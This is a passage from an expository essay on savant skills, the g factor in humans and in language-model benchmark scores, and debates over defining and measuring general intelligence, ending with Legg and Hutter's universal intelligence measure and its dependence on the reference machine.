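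Jensen later tested Devi in his laboratory. Myers, Carey and Szűcs (2017), in *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children*, list an advanced version of Raven's matrices, digit span, and five reaction-time tasks. In one task, Devi pressed a button as soon as a light appeared; in another, she saw up to seven digits and then quickly decided whether another digit had been among them. Myers and colleagues report that she showed no exceptional general abilities. According to Warne (2026), in *Who Was Shakuntala Devi?*, her reaction times were normal, and Jensen attributed her superior forward digit span to her knowledge of numbers. Jensen concluded that her skill depended largely on what she had stored in long-term memory, and not on "any unusual basic capacities".

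Ordinary reaction times alone would not rule out exceptional intelligence, because some people who reason very well are not especially quick at pressing buttons. Her unexceptional result on the matrices is more informative. But nothing suggests her general ability was low, and she managed a long international career and wrote several books.

Earlier calculators seem to have varied just as much. The website Dead Reckonings (2008) sorts them roughly by intelligence, placing Jedediah Buxton in the low group, Zerah Colburn in the average and George Parker Bidder in the exceptional. These placements are impressions drawn from a book, and Jensen's tests do not support the website's placement of Devi in the exceptional group. MacTutor's *Memory, mental arithmetic and mathematics* adds that the calculators without other mathematical skills usually had no education, which could have made them seem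 less intelligent than they were. Still, Young's savants and Devi show that exceptional calculation does not guarantee exceptional general intelligence, or even average intelligence.

### Savant skills in autistic children

Individual cases cannot show whether people with savant skills are usually more or less intelligent than others. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant* (Daniel and Menashe, 2020) used data on 2,744 autistic children whose parents had answered questions about five kinds of skill: visuospatial ability, music, drawing, reading and computation. It counted a child as a savant if a parent reported at least one skill that was definitely above both the child's general level and the population's normal level. The 712 children (25.9%) who met this standard had an average IQ of 95.8, compared with 75.9 for the rest.

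Low intelligence is therefore not typical of autistic children with a reported talent. Their IQ scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly 15% of the talented children had an IQ below 70, compared with about 41% of the other autistic children. The talent did not necessarily make them more intelligent, since a child with a higher IQ may find it easier to develop a skill and has less far to go before a parent considers it better than normal. The talented group's average was still slightly below 100, the general population's average, so these figures give no reason to expect a child with a savant skill to be exceptionally intelligent.

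Estimates of how common such skills are vary widely. Bouvet and colleagues mention a popular figure of one in 200 autistic people, which they consider much too low. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* (Mottron, Ostrolenk and Gagnon, 2021) cites one sample in which parents reported a talent in 46% and another in which 62.5% had an isolated skill. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) points out that the results depend on the criteria. Many more children qualify if a skill only has to stand out from the child's other abilities than if it has to exceed what most people can do.

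Parents know their children well and may have seen a skill that never comes up in a clinic. Daniel and Menashe cite studies that tested some of the skills parents reported, and these suggest that the reports are a good guide. But parents can miss a skill. F.C.'s parents did not know that he could calculate dates until the researchers tested him. Parents' reports can also give a misleading impression of how good a child is. *Interests and Strengths in Autism, Useful but Misunderstood* describes a boy whose parents said that he was better at copying Lego models than at most other things, but who needed an adult's help every few steps when clinicians watched him. Copying models may have been one of his better skills, but it was not exceptional. Even an accurate report that a child gets dates right does not show whether the child is remembering, following a rule or guessing from a similar date.

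### Why do some people develop savant skills?

Practice can greatly improve calculation. Minati and Sigala describe an experiment in which two undergraduates became much faster at mental arithmetic after at least 175 hours of practice over three years. Most people would not want to practise calendar calculation for that long, so a theory of savant skills has to explain why some people do, or why they need less practice than others.

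The psychologists Happé and Vital suggested that some autistic people are less interested in social life, which leaves them more time and attention for a skill. Simner and colleagues proposed that savants have an obsessive urge to rehearse. Baron-Cohen and colleagues emphasised attention to detail and systemising, the drive to find the rules that govern a system. Someone with these traits might quickly notice that if 1 March is a Sunday, then 1 November is too.

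Mottron and colleagues propose a different way of learning, called veridical mapping. They think autistic people are especially good at detecting repeated structures and at linking the corresponding parts of two structures. F.C. links the notes of the scale to the days of the week, from C for Monday to B for Sunday. He told Bouvet and colleagues that he uses the notes to calculate dates.

Hughes and colleagues compared these theories in 2018. Their first experiment gave questionnaires to 44 autistic adults who said they had a savant skill, 36 autistic adults without one, and 31 adults with neither autism nor a savant skill. The savants reported no worse social or communication skills than the other autistic adults, which counts against Happé and Vital's theory. They scored higher on systemising and sensory sensitivity, and on one of four kinds of obsessional trait, which includes taking a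 long time to get things "just right". They did not score higher on attention to detail, but the data were too weak to show whether the groups differed. All of these results rely on people's descriptions of themselves, including whether they had a savant skill.

In the second experiment, thirteen savants, none of whom reported being able to calculate dates already, took the same calendar lessons as the 35 controls and ten other autistic adults. The savants were about as accurate as the controls, although they should have got more dates right if savants are better at picking up regularities. They were also slower. On the harder questions they took almost 18 seconds, compared with about 12 in each of the other groups. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers more carefully, which would fit the theory of obsessive practice. The savants might also have found the task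 harder, although they had been as good as the others at mental addition.

This was a weak test of veridical mapping, because the researchers told everyone the rules, and the theory is mainly about people who discover them without help. With only 13 savants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate advantage. The best-supported conclusion is that an unusual willingness to practise and an interest in systems both contribute to savant skills, but neither experiment followed anyone while they developed one.

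Minati and Sigala suggest that practice gradually replaces effortful calculation with retrieval from memory, and Y.V.'s brain scans are consistent with this. When he worked on familiar dates, the most highly connected regions included areas associated with memory. For remote dates, they were mostly in frontal areas associated with planning and control. The scans are weak evidence because they come from one man and because, as Myers and colleagues warn, a brain region usually takes part in many mental processes, so activity there does not show which one is happening. Y.V.'s own account is more direct evidence. He says he uses remembered associations for close dates and needs extra steps for remote ones.

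### Savants who discover the rules themselves

Learning a rule from a teacher is much easier than discovering it. According to Mottron and colleagues, some autistic people come to understand the laws behind calendars after seeing a limited number of them, without using an explicit algorithm. They can name the weekday of 31 July 1914, and can list the years in which March begins on a Friday just as quickly. If so, they are inferring a general rule from particular cases, which Shereshevsky failed to do with his table of numbers. This is called induction, and it is a large part of what Raven's matrices are meant to measure. Their apparent use of induction is the best reason to think that a savant skill can involve real intelligence.

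Reversed questions are important because the rule used for 31 July 1914 only turns dates into weekdays. Someone who knew only that rule would have to try one year after another to find those in which March begins on a Friday. In the twentieth century the first five are 1901, 1907, 1912, 1918 and 1929, which are not evenly spaced. A person who can list them immediately must know the calendar in some other way. F.C. answered 16 of 20 reversed questions correctly.

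Memory could also explain how calendar savants name the years in which March begins on a Friday. Young's savants knew the 14 yearly calendars, and March begins on a Friday in only two of them. Someone who has also memorised which calendar belongs to which year can work out either the weekday for a given date or the years in which a date falls on a given weekday.

A better test would use dates outside any calendar the savant has seen. Twentieth-century calendars have a leap year every four years, but 1900 was not a leap year. A savant who had worked out the pattern from those calendars alone would probably assume that it was, and would get dates in 1899 wrong by one day. That mistake would be good evidence of induction, because no real calendar contains it. Young's finding that savants could manage only a limited range of dates suggests that many of them do not extend the pattern far. But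 some may do so, and even noticing the regularities within a few decades takes some reasoning. Most adults have used calendars all their lives without realising that January and October usually start on the same weekday.

Induction confined to calendars would still not be general intelligence. A date a savant has never considered is only a new question of a familiar kind, like a new position for a chess computer. An examiner could test whether the ability extends further by inventing a calendar with an eight-day week and 25-day months, letting the savant study a few pages of it, and comparing his progress with that of people who have never calculated dates. Young's savants, who had trouble changing their strategies, would probably find this difficult. Someone who learned the new calendar unusually quickly would have shown more than stored knowledge, but the examiner would then need to try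 problems unrelated to dates or numbers.

There is a little evidence of this wider kind. Pring and Hermelin (2002), in *Numbers and Letters*, found that an autistic calendar calculator could also do tasks that involved associating letters with numbers, without having practised them. These tasks are fairly close to calendar calculation, since letters and numbers come in a fixed order, as days and months do. Raven's matrices, on which F.C. was tested, are further from it because they use abstract shapes. If he is a good general reasoner, the evidence comes from his result on the matrices. An examiner who knew only that he could calculate dates would have had no good way to tell him apart from a savant who had memorised the 14 calendars.

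## Is general intelligence one thing or many?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In a large group, scores on every pair of tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The average correlation in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Someone with a large vocabulary is therefore likely to be better than average at arithmetic and at mentally rotating shapes, although there are many exceptions.

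The positive manifold is the main reason for thinking that general intelligence is a single thing. Savants seem to be a reason to doubt this, since one of their abilities far exceeds the rest. The answer affects how to test for general intelligence. A few good tests might be enough if there is one underlying ability, but if there are many, a candidate could pass any short list of tests and still lack an important one.

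### How psychologists extract a g factor

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, described the positive manifold in 1904 and proposed that a single quantity, *g*, explained it. The g factor, the statistical version of this idea, represents what scores on different mental tests have in common.

One way to extract the general factor is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most between people. Suppose many people take tests of digit memory, vocabulary, mental rotation and matrix puzzles, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. A psychologist first converts each score into standard deviations above or below that test's average. Each test then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the total variance is 4.

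Because the tests all correlate equally, they get equal weights. The squares of the four weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce a larger variance. Each weight is therefore 0.5. The plain sum of the four scores has a variance of 10, because each test contributes 1 and each of the six pairs contributes twice its correlation of 0.5, which is also 1. Multiplying the sum by 0.5 reduces its variance to a quarter, or 2.5. The first component therefore captures 2.5 of the total variance of 4, or 62.5%. If the tests were unrelated, no component could capture more than 25%.

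A related method, factor analysis, gives a lower figure for the same scores because it excludes whatever is specific to each test. If each test correlates at 0.71 with an unseen common factor, any two tests will correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, and the factor will account for half of the variance. In real human data, Ilić and Gignac put the share at 40 to 50%. Percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

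The g factor summarizes the positive correlations among mental tests, known as the positive manifold. Extracting it does not prove that there is anything general in the mind, because whenever all the correlations are positive, the first component must mathematically give every test a positive weight. The factor therefore needs an explanation as much as the correlations do. It is still stable and useful. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that g factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with each other, and that g predicts people's education, job performance and health.

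### What the composite hides

Now suppose one person scores 4 standard deviations above average on digit memory and 2 below average on each of the other three tests. The sum is 4 − 6, or −2. Since the sum has a standard deviation of about 3.16 (the square root of 10), this person is 0.63 standard deviations below average, which corresponds to an IQ of about 91. Someone who scored half a standard deviation below average on all four tests would get the same result. The composite makes an extreme savant look unremarkable, much as Peek's overall IQ of 87 did.

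This profile is also very unusual given the correlations between the tests. Among people who score +4 on digit memory, a correlation of 0.5 predicts an average of +2 on each of the other tests, but this person averages −2. The gap between this person's digit memory and the average of the other three scores is more than seven times the typical gap. If the scores followed bell curves, practically nobody would have such a profile. Savants are more common than that, so correlations among ordinary people must poorly describe how savants' abilities develop.

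### Why do the tests correlate?

Spearman attributed the correlations between tests to one underlying capacity, which he compared to mental energy. If people differ in this capacity and every test uses it, all the tests will correlate. Later psychologists identified the capacity with the speed or efficiency of the brain, or with a particular network of brain regions.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations do not require any such capacity. He suggested that the mind contains many small processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. If a mind had 1,000 independent processes and each test used a random half, any two tests would share about 250 of the 500 processes that each one uses, and their scores would correlate at 250/500, or 0.5. This matches the correlations in the four-test example, although no process in this mind is involved in everything it does. Kovacs and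 Conway later developed a theory of this kind, in which the processes that control attention overlap with many others.

Abilities might also help one another grow, a theory known as mutualism. A child who reads well can learn more from a mathematics book, and a child who reasons well can more easily work out what unfamiliar words mean. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that abilities that start out unrelated can become correlated in this way. Supporters of mutualism and of Thomson's theory accept the g factor as a statistical fact but deny that it reflects a single cause.

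The correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right, because all three predict them. Experiments could help distinguish them. If there is one capacity, anything that raises it should improve performance on every test, whereas improving one of Thomson's processes should help only with the tests that use it. Working memory training has failed to improve fluid intelligence, which fits Thomson's theory well but does not refute Spearman's, because the training may never have changed the underlying capacity.

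This dispute affects how tests should be designed. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, contrasts two ways of justifying the choice of questions. One is to claim that they represent every aspect of the ability, which is impossible to prove for something like intelligence because people can use it in infinitely many situations. The other is to show that the ability causes the answers, in which case the examiner needs only questions that it clearly affects. A doctor can take a temperature in one place because a fever raises it throughout the body. An intelligence test can work in a similar way if Spearman was right; otherwise, the choice of questions matters much more.

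### Do savants refute g?

The psychologist Howard Gardner argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several separate intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial, logical-mathematical and bodily ones. One of his criteria for a separate intelligence was that some savants and prodigies excel in it. If a person can be an outstanding musician while struggling with nearly everything else, musical ability must depend at least partly on something the other abilities do not share.

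That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the abilities are unrelated in most people. A wheelchair racer may have very strong arms and very weak legs, yet arm and leg strength still correlate across the population because people who exercise tend to strengthen both. The positive manifold is likewise a pattern across a population. If digit memory and vocabulary had a correlation of 0.50 in a group of 1,000 people, adding the imaginary savant with scores of +4 and −2 would lower it only to about 0.49.

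Savants rule out any theory in which g alone determines how well someone does at everything, but Spearman did not hold such a theory. He thought that each test also draws on an ability specific to it, and in the four-test example that ability accounts for half of the variance in each score.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, follows Gardner in calling the correlations between human intellectual skills poor. This overstates the evidence, since an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 is moderate. A better defence of Gardner is that standard test batteries leave out music, movement and the understanding of other people, so their g factor may be a poor guide to those abilities.

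### A general factor in AI models

Researchers have recently applied the same analysis to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of questions for AI, as a mental test.

The psychologists Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Their 12 tests covered common sense, mathematics, reading, law, medicine and other subjects. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Both figures are higher than in people. They also found one narrower ability, a mixture of reading and specialised knowledge, although they had expected four, modelled on those in human intelligence research.

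Part of the difference from humans comes from the tests. Many contained hundreds of questions, which reduces random error and raises the correlations. The six shortest tests had an average correlation of 0.63. The tests were also fairly similar to one another, and none involved spatial ability. Even so, the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test are also similar to one another, and their average correlation is only 0.55 to 0.60. Ilić and Gignac decided not to call their factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because the models' scores might reflect what they had learned rather than an ability to solve new problems.

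In a later analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even larger factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. They saw this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. They also tested up to ten models on a version of Raven's matrices with pictures, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. In people, Raven's matrices are among the tests most closely related to g. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the general factor in AI models may not be the same as the human one.

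Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, similarly found that models that did better on a benchmark of abstract puzzles were not necessarily better at giving answers that people preferred. So even when a general factor explains much of the variation in scores across one set of benchmarks, it may not explain scores on another benchmark.

### What rises and falls in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*

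Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed as models have improved. His data cover 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing. Only 22 models had results on all four of his main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. He grouped these models into four periods and calculated the first principal component for each period.

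| Period | Models | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The models' scores rose throughout, but the share of the differences between models that a single number could account for rose and then fell. In 2023 a model that was better at mathematics was nearly always better at programming and general knowledge too. Krakauer thinks this became less true as companies stopped simply building larger models and began to specialise, for example by training some models to reason at length before answering.

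The sample is too small to establish the fall. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, which removes any real relationship between the benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in 20. Chance would produce that figure more often with only four models, as in the last period, so the 64% for that period does not show that a general factor still existed or that it had weakened. Krakauer says he cannot confirm a second factor statistically in any period. His data also end a year ago, before the current generation of models.

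Even if the correlations between benchmarks really fell, a ceiling effect could be the cause. Once most models score over 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and may largely reflect ambiguous questions or luck. The benchmark's correlations with others would then drop even if the models had not specialised. Krakauer discusses this effect as a problem for comparing periods, but attributes the decline to specialisation.

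He also reports that after he removed the general factor from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the method itself produces negative correlations. Removing the general factor leaves each model with scores that add up to roughly zero, so a model above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on another. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25 whether or not models trade some abilities for others. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated positively, as did school arithmetic and programming, which may indicate two narrower groups of abilities.

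### Could training and size produce the factor?

A general factor can appear among systems that have no general ability. If a hundred people had Peek's memory but could not reason, and each had read between 10 and 9,000 randomly chosen books, those who had read the most would tend to do best on tests of history, music, geography and law. All the tests would correlate, and the first component would be large, but it would measure only how many books each person had read.

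Language models resemble these imaginary readers in some ways. They learn from enormous, overlapping collections of text, and a model that has learned from more text is likely to do better in many subjects at once. A larger model, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), can also retain more of that text. Companies try to improve on all the benchmarks that matter, so newer models tend to beat older ones on every test. Comparing models of different sizes and dates is a little like giving the same tests to children aged 5 to 15. The older children would do better at vocabulary, arithmetic and drawing, so a strong general factor would partly reflect age. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age.

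Model size explains only part of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the factor, accounting for 29% of its variance. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured how strongly 19 language and reasoning tasks correlated with each other before and after adjusting for the number of parameters. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the level found in people. When Krakauer adjusted for release date, the share of variance explained by the first component of his five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%.

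Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for size. In his simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In his preferred analysis, which takes size into account, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But that analysis also changed the scale of the scores, stretching out differences near 0% and 100%. When Kearns changed the scale without including size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Whether an analysis finds one large factor or several can therefore depend on how the researcher expresses the scores.

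Adjusting for size may also remove too much, because if size makes models better by giving them a more general ability, the adjustment removes some of that ability's effect. The correlation that remains may still reflect training, since models of the same size can learn from very different amounts of text. A better experiment would be to train many models of the same size on the same amount of text, vary only the subjects, and check whether models that learned more law also improved at mathematics. Until someone does this, the general factor shows that benchmark scores tend to rise together, but not that the models have an ability they could use on unfamiliar tasks.

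### Is every single scale arbitrary?

Other critics object to the idea of a single scale, whatever the correlations turn out to be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say that it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Because there are an enormous number of both, getting a single score requires sorting them into types, measuring success on each type and deciding how much each type counts. They argue that no way of doing this is privileged, and that two equally plausible formulas might give the same system very different scores.

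They add that giving most weight to what humans do well is unfair to non-humans. People cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all human plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. A dolphin that judged humans by its own standards would think them very limited.

A measure of general intelligence can be useful even though the weights given to different tasks are a choice. Statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. No basket is uniquely correct, and a pensioner's would differ from a student's, but if the price of almost everything doubles, every sensible basket will show high inflation. Similarly, if one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it will score higher overall whatever positive weights one chooses.

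Some comparisons are nearly as clear even when each side is better at something. Suppose a test covers 100 kinds of task. A calculator scores 100% on arithmetic and zero on the other 99, while an adult scores 10% on arithmetic and 80% on everything else. The calculator wins only if arithmetic carries more than 47% of the total weight, and nobody who wanted to measure general intelligence would choose that weighting. The argument from arbitrary weights is stronger when both sides have many strengths and many weaknesses, as with a person and what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a savant system. Two reasonable examiners could then disagree about which is more intelligent, and there may be no fact that would settle it.

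How much the weights matter depends partly on how strongly abilities correlate. If the correlations are strong, different weights rank the candidates in almost the same order, which is why independently constructed human IQ tests agree so well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses less information in that case. Their argument is therefore weakest for comparing ordinary people with each other, and strongest for comparing people, animals and machines, where nobody has established that the same correlations hold.

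One can also measure breadth without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. Dhar and colleagues propose defining generality as average performance over a stated range of tasks, with no claim about what produces it. They recognise that an average can hide important differences. For example, two systems might each pass 80% of the tasks, but one might fail only the hardest while the other fails some trivial ones. They therefore recommend plotting success against difficulty, and regard a system as more general if its successes are concentrated among the easier tasks and drop off sharply beyond a certain difficulty.

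This would reveal many savant profiles, but the formula makes sense only for comparing systems of similar ability. It measures how widely a system's successes are spread over the range of difficulty, and gives a higher generality to a smaller spread. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder would therefore count as about 11 times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. Someone also has to choose the tasks and rate their difficulty, so the choice that worried Chilson and Schwitzgebel remains, though it is now explicit.

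### Are humans general at all?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans, usually treated as the standard example of general intelligence, are specialists. Evolution equipped people for tasks that mattered to their survival, such as walking, seeing and planning, and these feel easy even though they are difficult for machines. People are much worse at many other things but seldom notice. Magnus Carlsen, the world's best chess player, seems brilliant only because other humans are so bad at chess, and a program running on an ordinary computer can beat him.

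Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to this view in December 2025 after Yann LeCun, one of the paper's co-authors, expressed it publicly. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which concerns success across all computable environments. He argued that the human brain is extremely general because, like an idealised computer, it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

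Neither side's argument helps much in recognising general intelligence. A very simple computer could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory and the right program, so Hassabis's standard would not distinguish a flexible mind from a savant. The fraction of all possible problems a mind can solve is a poor standard too. Ten yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 different combinations of answers, and there are 2^1024 possible rules for sorting those combinations into two groups. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so a mind could apply one only by memorising a long list, and being unable to master most of them is hardly a weakness.

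The better reply to Goldfeder and colleagues is that "general" is a matter of degree. A general store does not sell everything, but it sells many more kinds of goods than a shoe shop. Most adults can learn to read, drive, keep accounts and follow a legal argument, and none of these tasks existed when the human brain evolved. Chess did not exist then either, so people's ability to learn it is some evidence of breadth, even if machines play it better. Peek had trouble with kinds of reasoning that most adults manage easily, and we need a word for that difference.

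The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Such a system would be general in the ordinary sense of the word, although they avoid the term. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so they too have yet to settle how much weight each task should get.

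### A proof that generality is relative

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) offers a mathematical proof that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no absolute meaning. The paper defines AGI by a list of requirements, such as succeeding at most tasks, learning new ones quickly and benefiting from earlier experience. Each requirement depends on a probability distribution over tasks, which is how likely the examiner is to choose each task.

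The central proof starts with any agent that does better on one task than on another. The agent can meet the standard if the task distribution always selects the task it does better on, but it fails if the distribution always selects the other. Whether the same agent has general intelligence therefore depends on the distribution.

The conclusion is correct, but the same proof would work for almost anything measured with an average. A student who is better at history than at physics would pass an exam on history alone and fail one on physics alone. This shows that a single-subject exam is a bad way to identify good students, not that good students don't exist. Likewise, a distribution that puts all its weight on one task is not a serious way to measure generality. The proof also leaves out some of Majumdar's own requirements, because success on one task does not show that an agent has benefited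 from earlier experience.

Majumdar's theorem does not support his more worrying claim that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can turn a pass into a failure. The theorem guarantees a failure only if the change is larger than the failure rate the test allows. Suppose the test allows an agent to fail 5% of the tasks, and the agent fails 1%. Moving 3% of the weight to tasks it cannot do would raise its failure rate to 4% at most, and it would still pass. A tiny change can make an agent fail only if it is already close to the limit, which is true of any test with a pass mark.

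Majumdar also argues that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it meets the definition. An examiner does not need such a program. Driving examiners cannot prove how a candidate will behave on every road, so they watch a sample of driving and accept that they will sometimes be wrong. Majumdar does establish that calling a system generally intelligent means very little until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up and how many failures are acceptable, all of which an operational test has to specify anyway.

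## Can general intelligence be defined for any agent, human or not?

Psychologists who test people can choose tasks that matter in human life, but a definition that also covers dolphins and chess computers needs another basis for choosing and weighting tasks. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six candidate definitions, including IQ scores and the ability to predict, and notes that none is widely accepted. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give the most mathematically ambitious of the six, defining universal intelligence as an agent's expected success across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily.

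### The formula

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but different environments reward different things. Animal trainers rely on the same arrangement, since a dog that only wants treats can still learn many tricks to get them.

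In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and each correct guess earns 0.1. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses one can expect a total of 0.5. An agent that always guesses two can expect 0.25. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

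Universal intelligence combines the agent's expected totals from all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, such as the 0.5 in the coin game. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have no short program. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition also needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run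 any program.

The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. Nobody can prove that 58 is wrong, yet most people would consider 10 the intelligent answer. If every possible continuation counted equally, no way of predicting would do better than any other, a result known as a "no free lunch" theorem. Unequal weights avoid this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure performance across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

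### A specialist and a generalist

A simple example with three environments shows how a savant skill scores under the formula. The specialist gets a perfect reward in environment C and none in the other two, while the generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
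| C | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 1 × 0.0625, or 0.0625. The generalist never does anything perfectly, but it scores 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625), or 0.2625, more than four times as much.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a very basic learning program that only records which action has earned the highest reward after each observation. Deep Blue can only play chess, which is one environment and has little weight in their measure because it is fairly complex. The basic program ranks higher because it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

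Memory and foresight improve the score further. One environment rewards the agent only when it does the opposite of what it did last time, which the basic program can't learn because it keeps no record of its own actions. Another works like a playground slide. The agent gets a small reward for each turn it rests at the bottom. It gets nothing for climbing, but it then slides down and gets a much larger reward. Over two turns, the total reward for climbing and sliding is about five times that for resting, so an agent that considers only its next reward makes the wrong choice.

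AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, but researchers are still developing the theory. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces a related agent that predicts the reward from its actions without modelling the environment. It is unclear where humans would fall on the scale, but Legg and Hutter suggest they might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

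### Changing the reference machine

The main objection to universal intelligence is that the ranking of agents depends on the reference machine. Suppose another machine has a built-in command for environment C, so that a 1-bit program produces it, while A and B need 3 and 4 bits. The weights are now 0.125 for A, 0.0625 for B and 0.5 for C. The specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist scores 0.6 × 0.6875, or 0.4125, so the specialist now ranks higher even though neither agent has changed.

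Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes each complexity by at most the length of that program. But the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000, and a difference of 100 bits by about 10^30.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how strongly an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. If an AIXI built for one reference machine goes left first, they construct an environment in which going left first means no reward ever again, and any other first action means full reward forever. They then choose a new reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, for example 99.9%. On the new scale, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that goes right first scores at least 0.999.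 They also proved that choosing the right reference machine can bring the score of any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, as close as one likes to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice of machine by calculating how easily different machines imitate each other, but the calculation had no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that need short translators. This would not exclude the trap for AIXI, because the trap is easy to describe and making everything else 1,000 times less likely adds only about 10 bits to each program. Leike and Hutter add that someone would still have to choose the reference machine for measuring the translators.

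Legg and Hutter knew about the problem in 2007, but expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness add in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a very powerful agent would do well on any machine if it could practise first. Practice would let AIXI learn not to go left, provided the examiner resets the environment afterwards.

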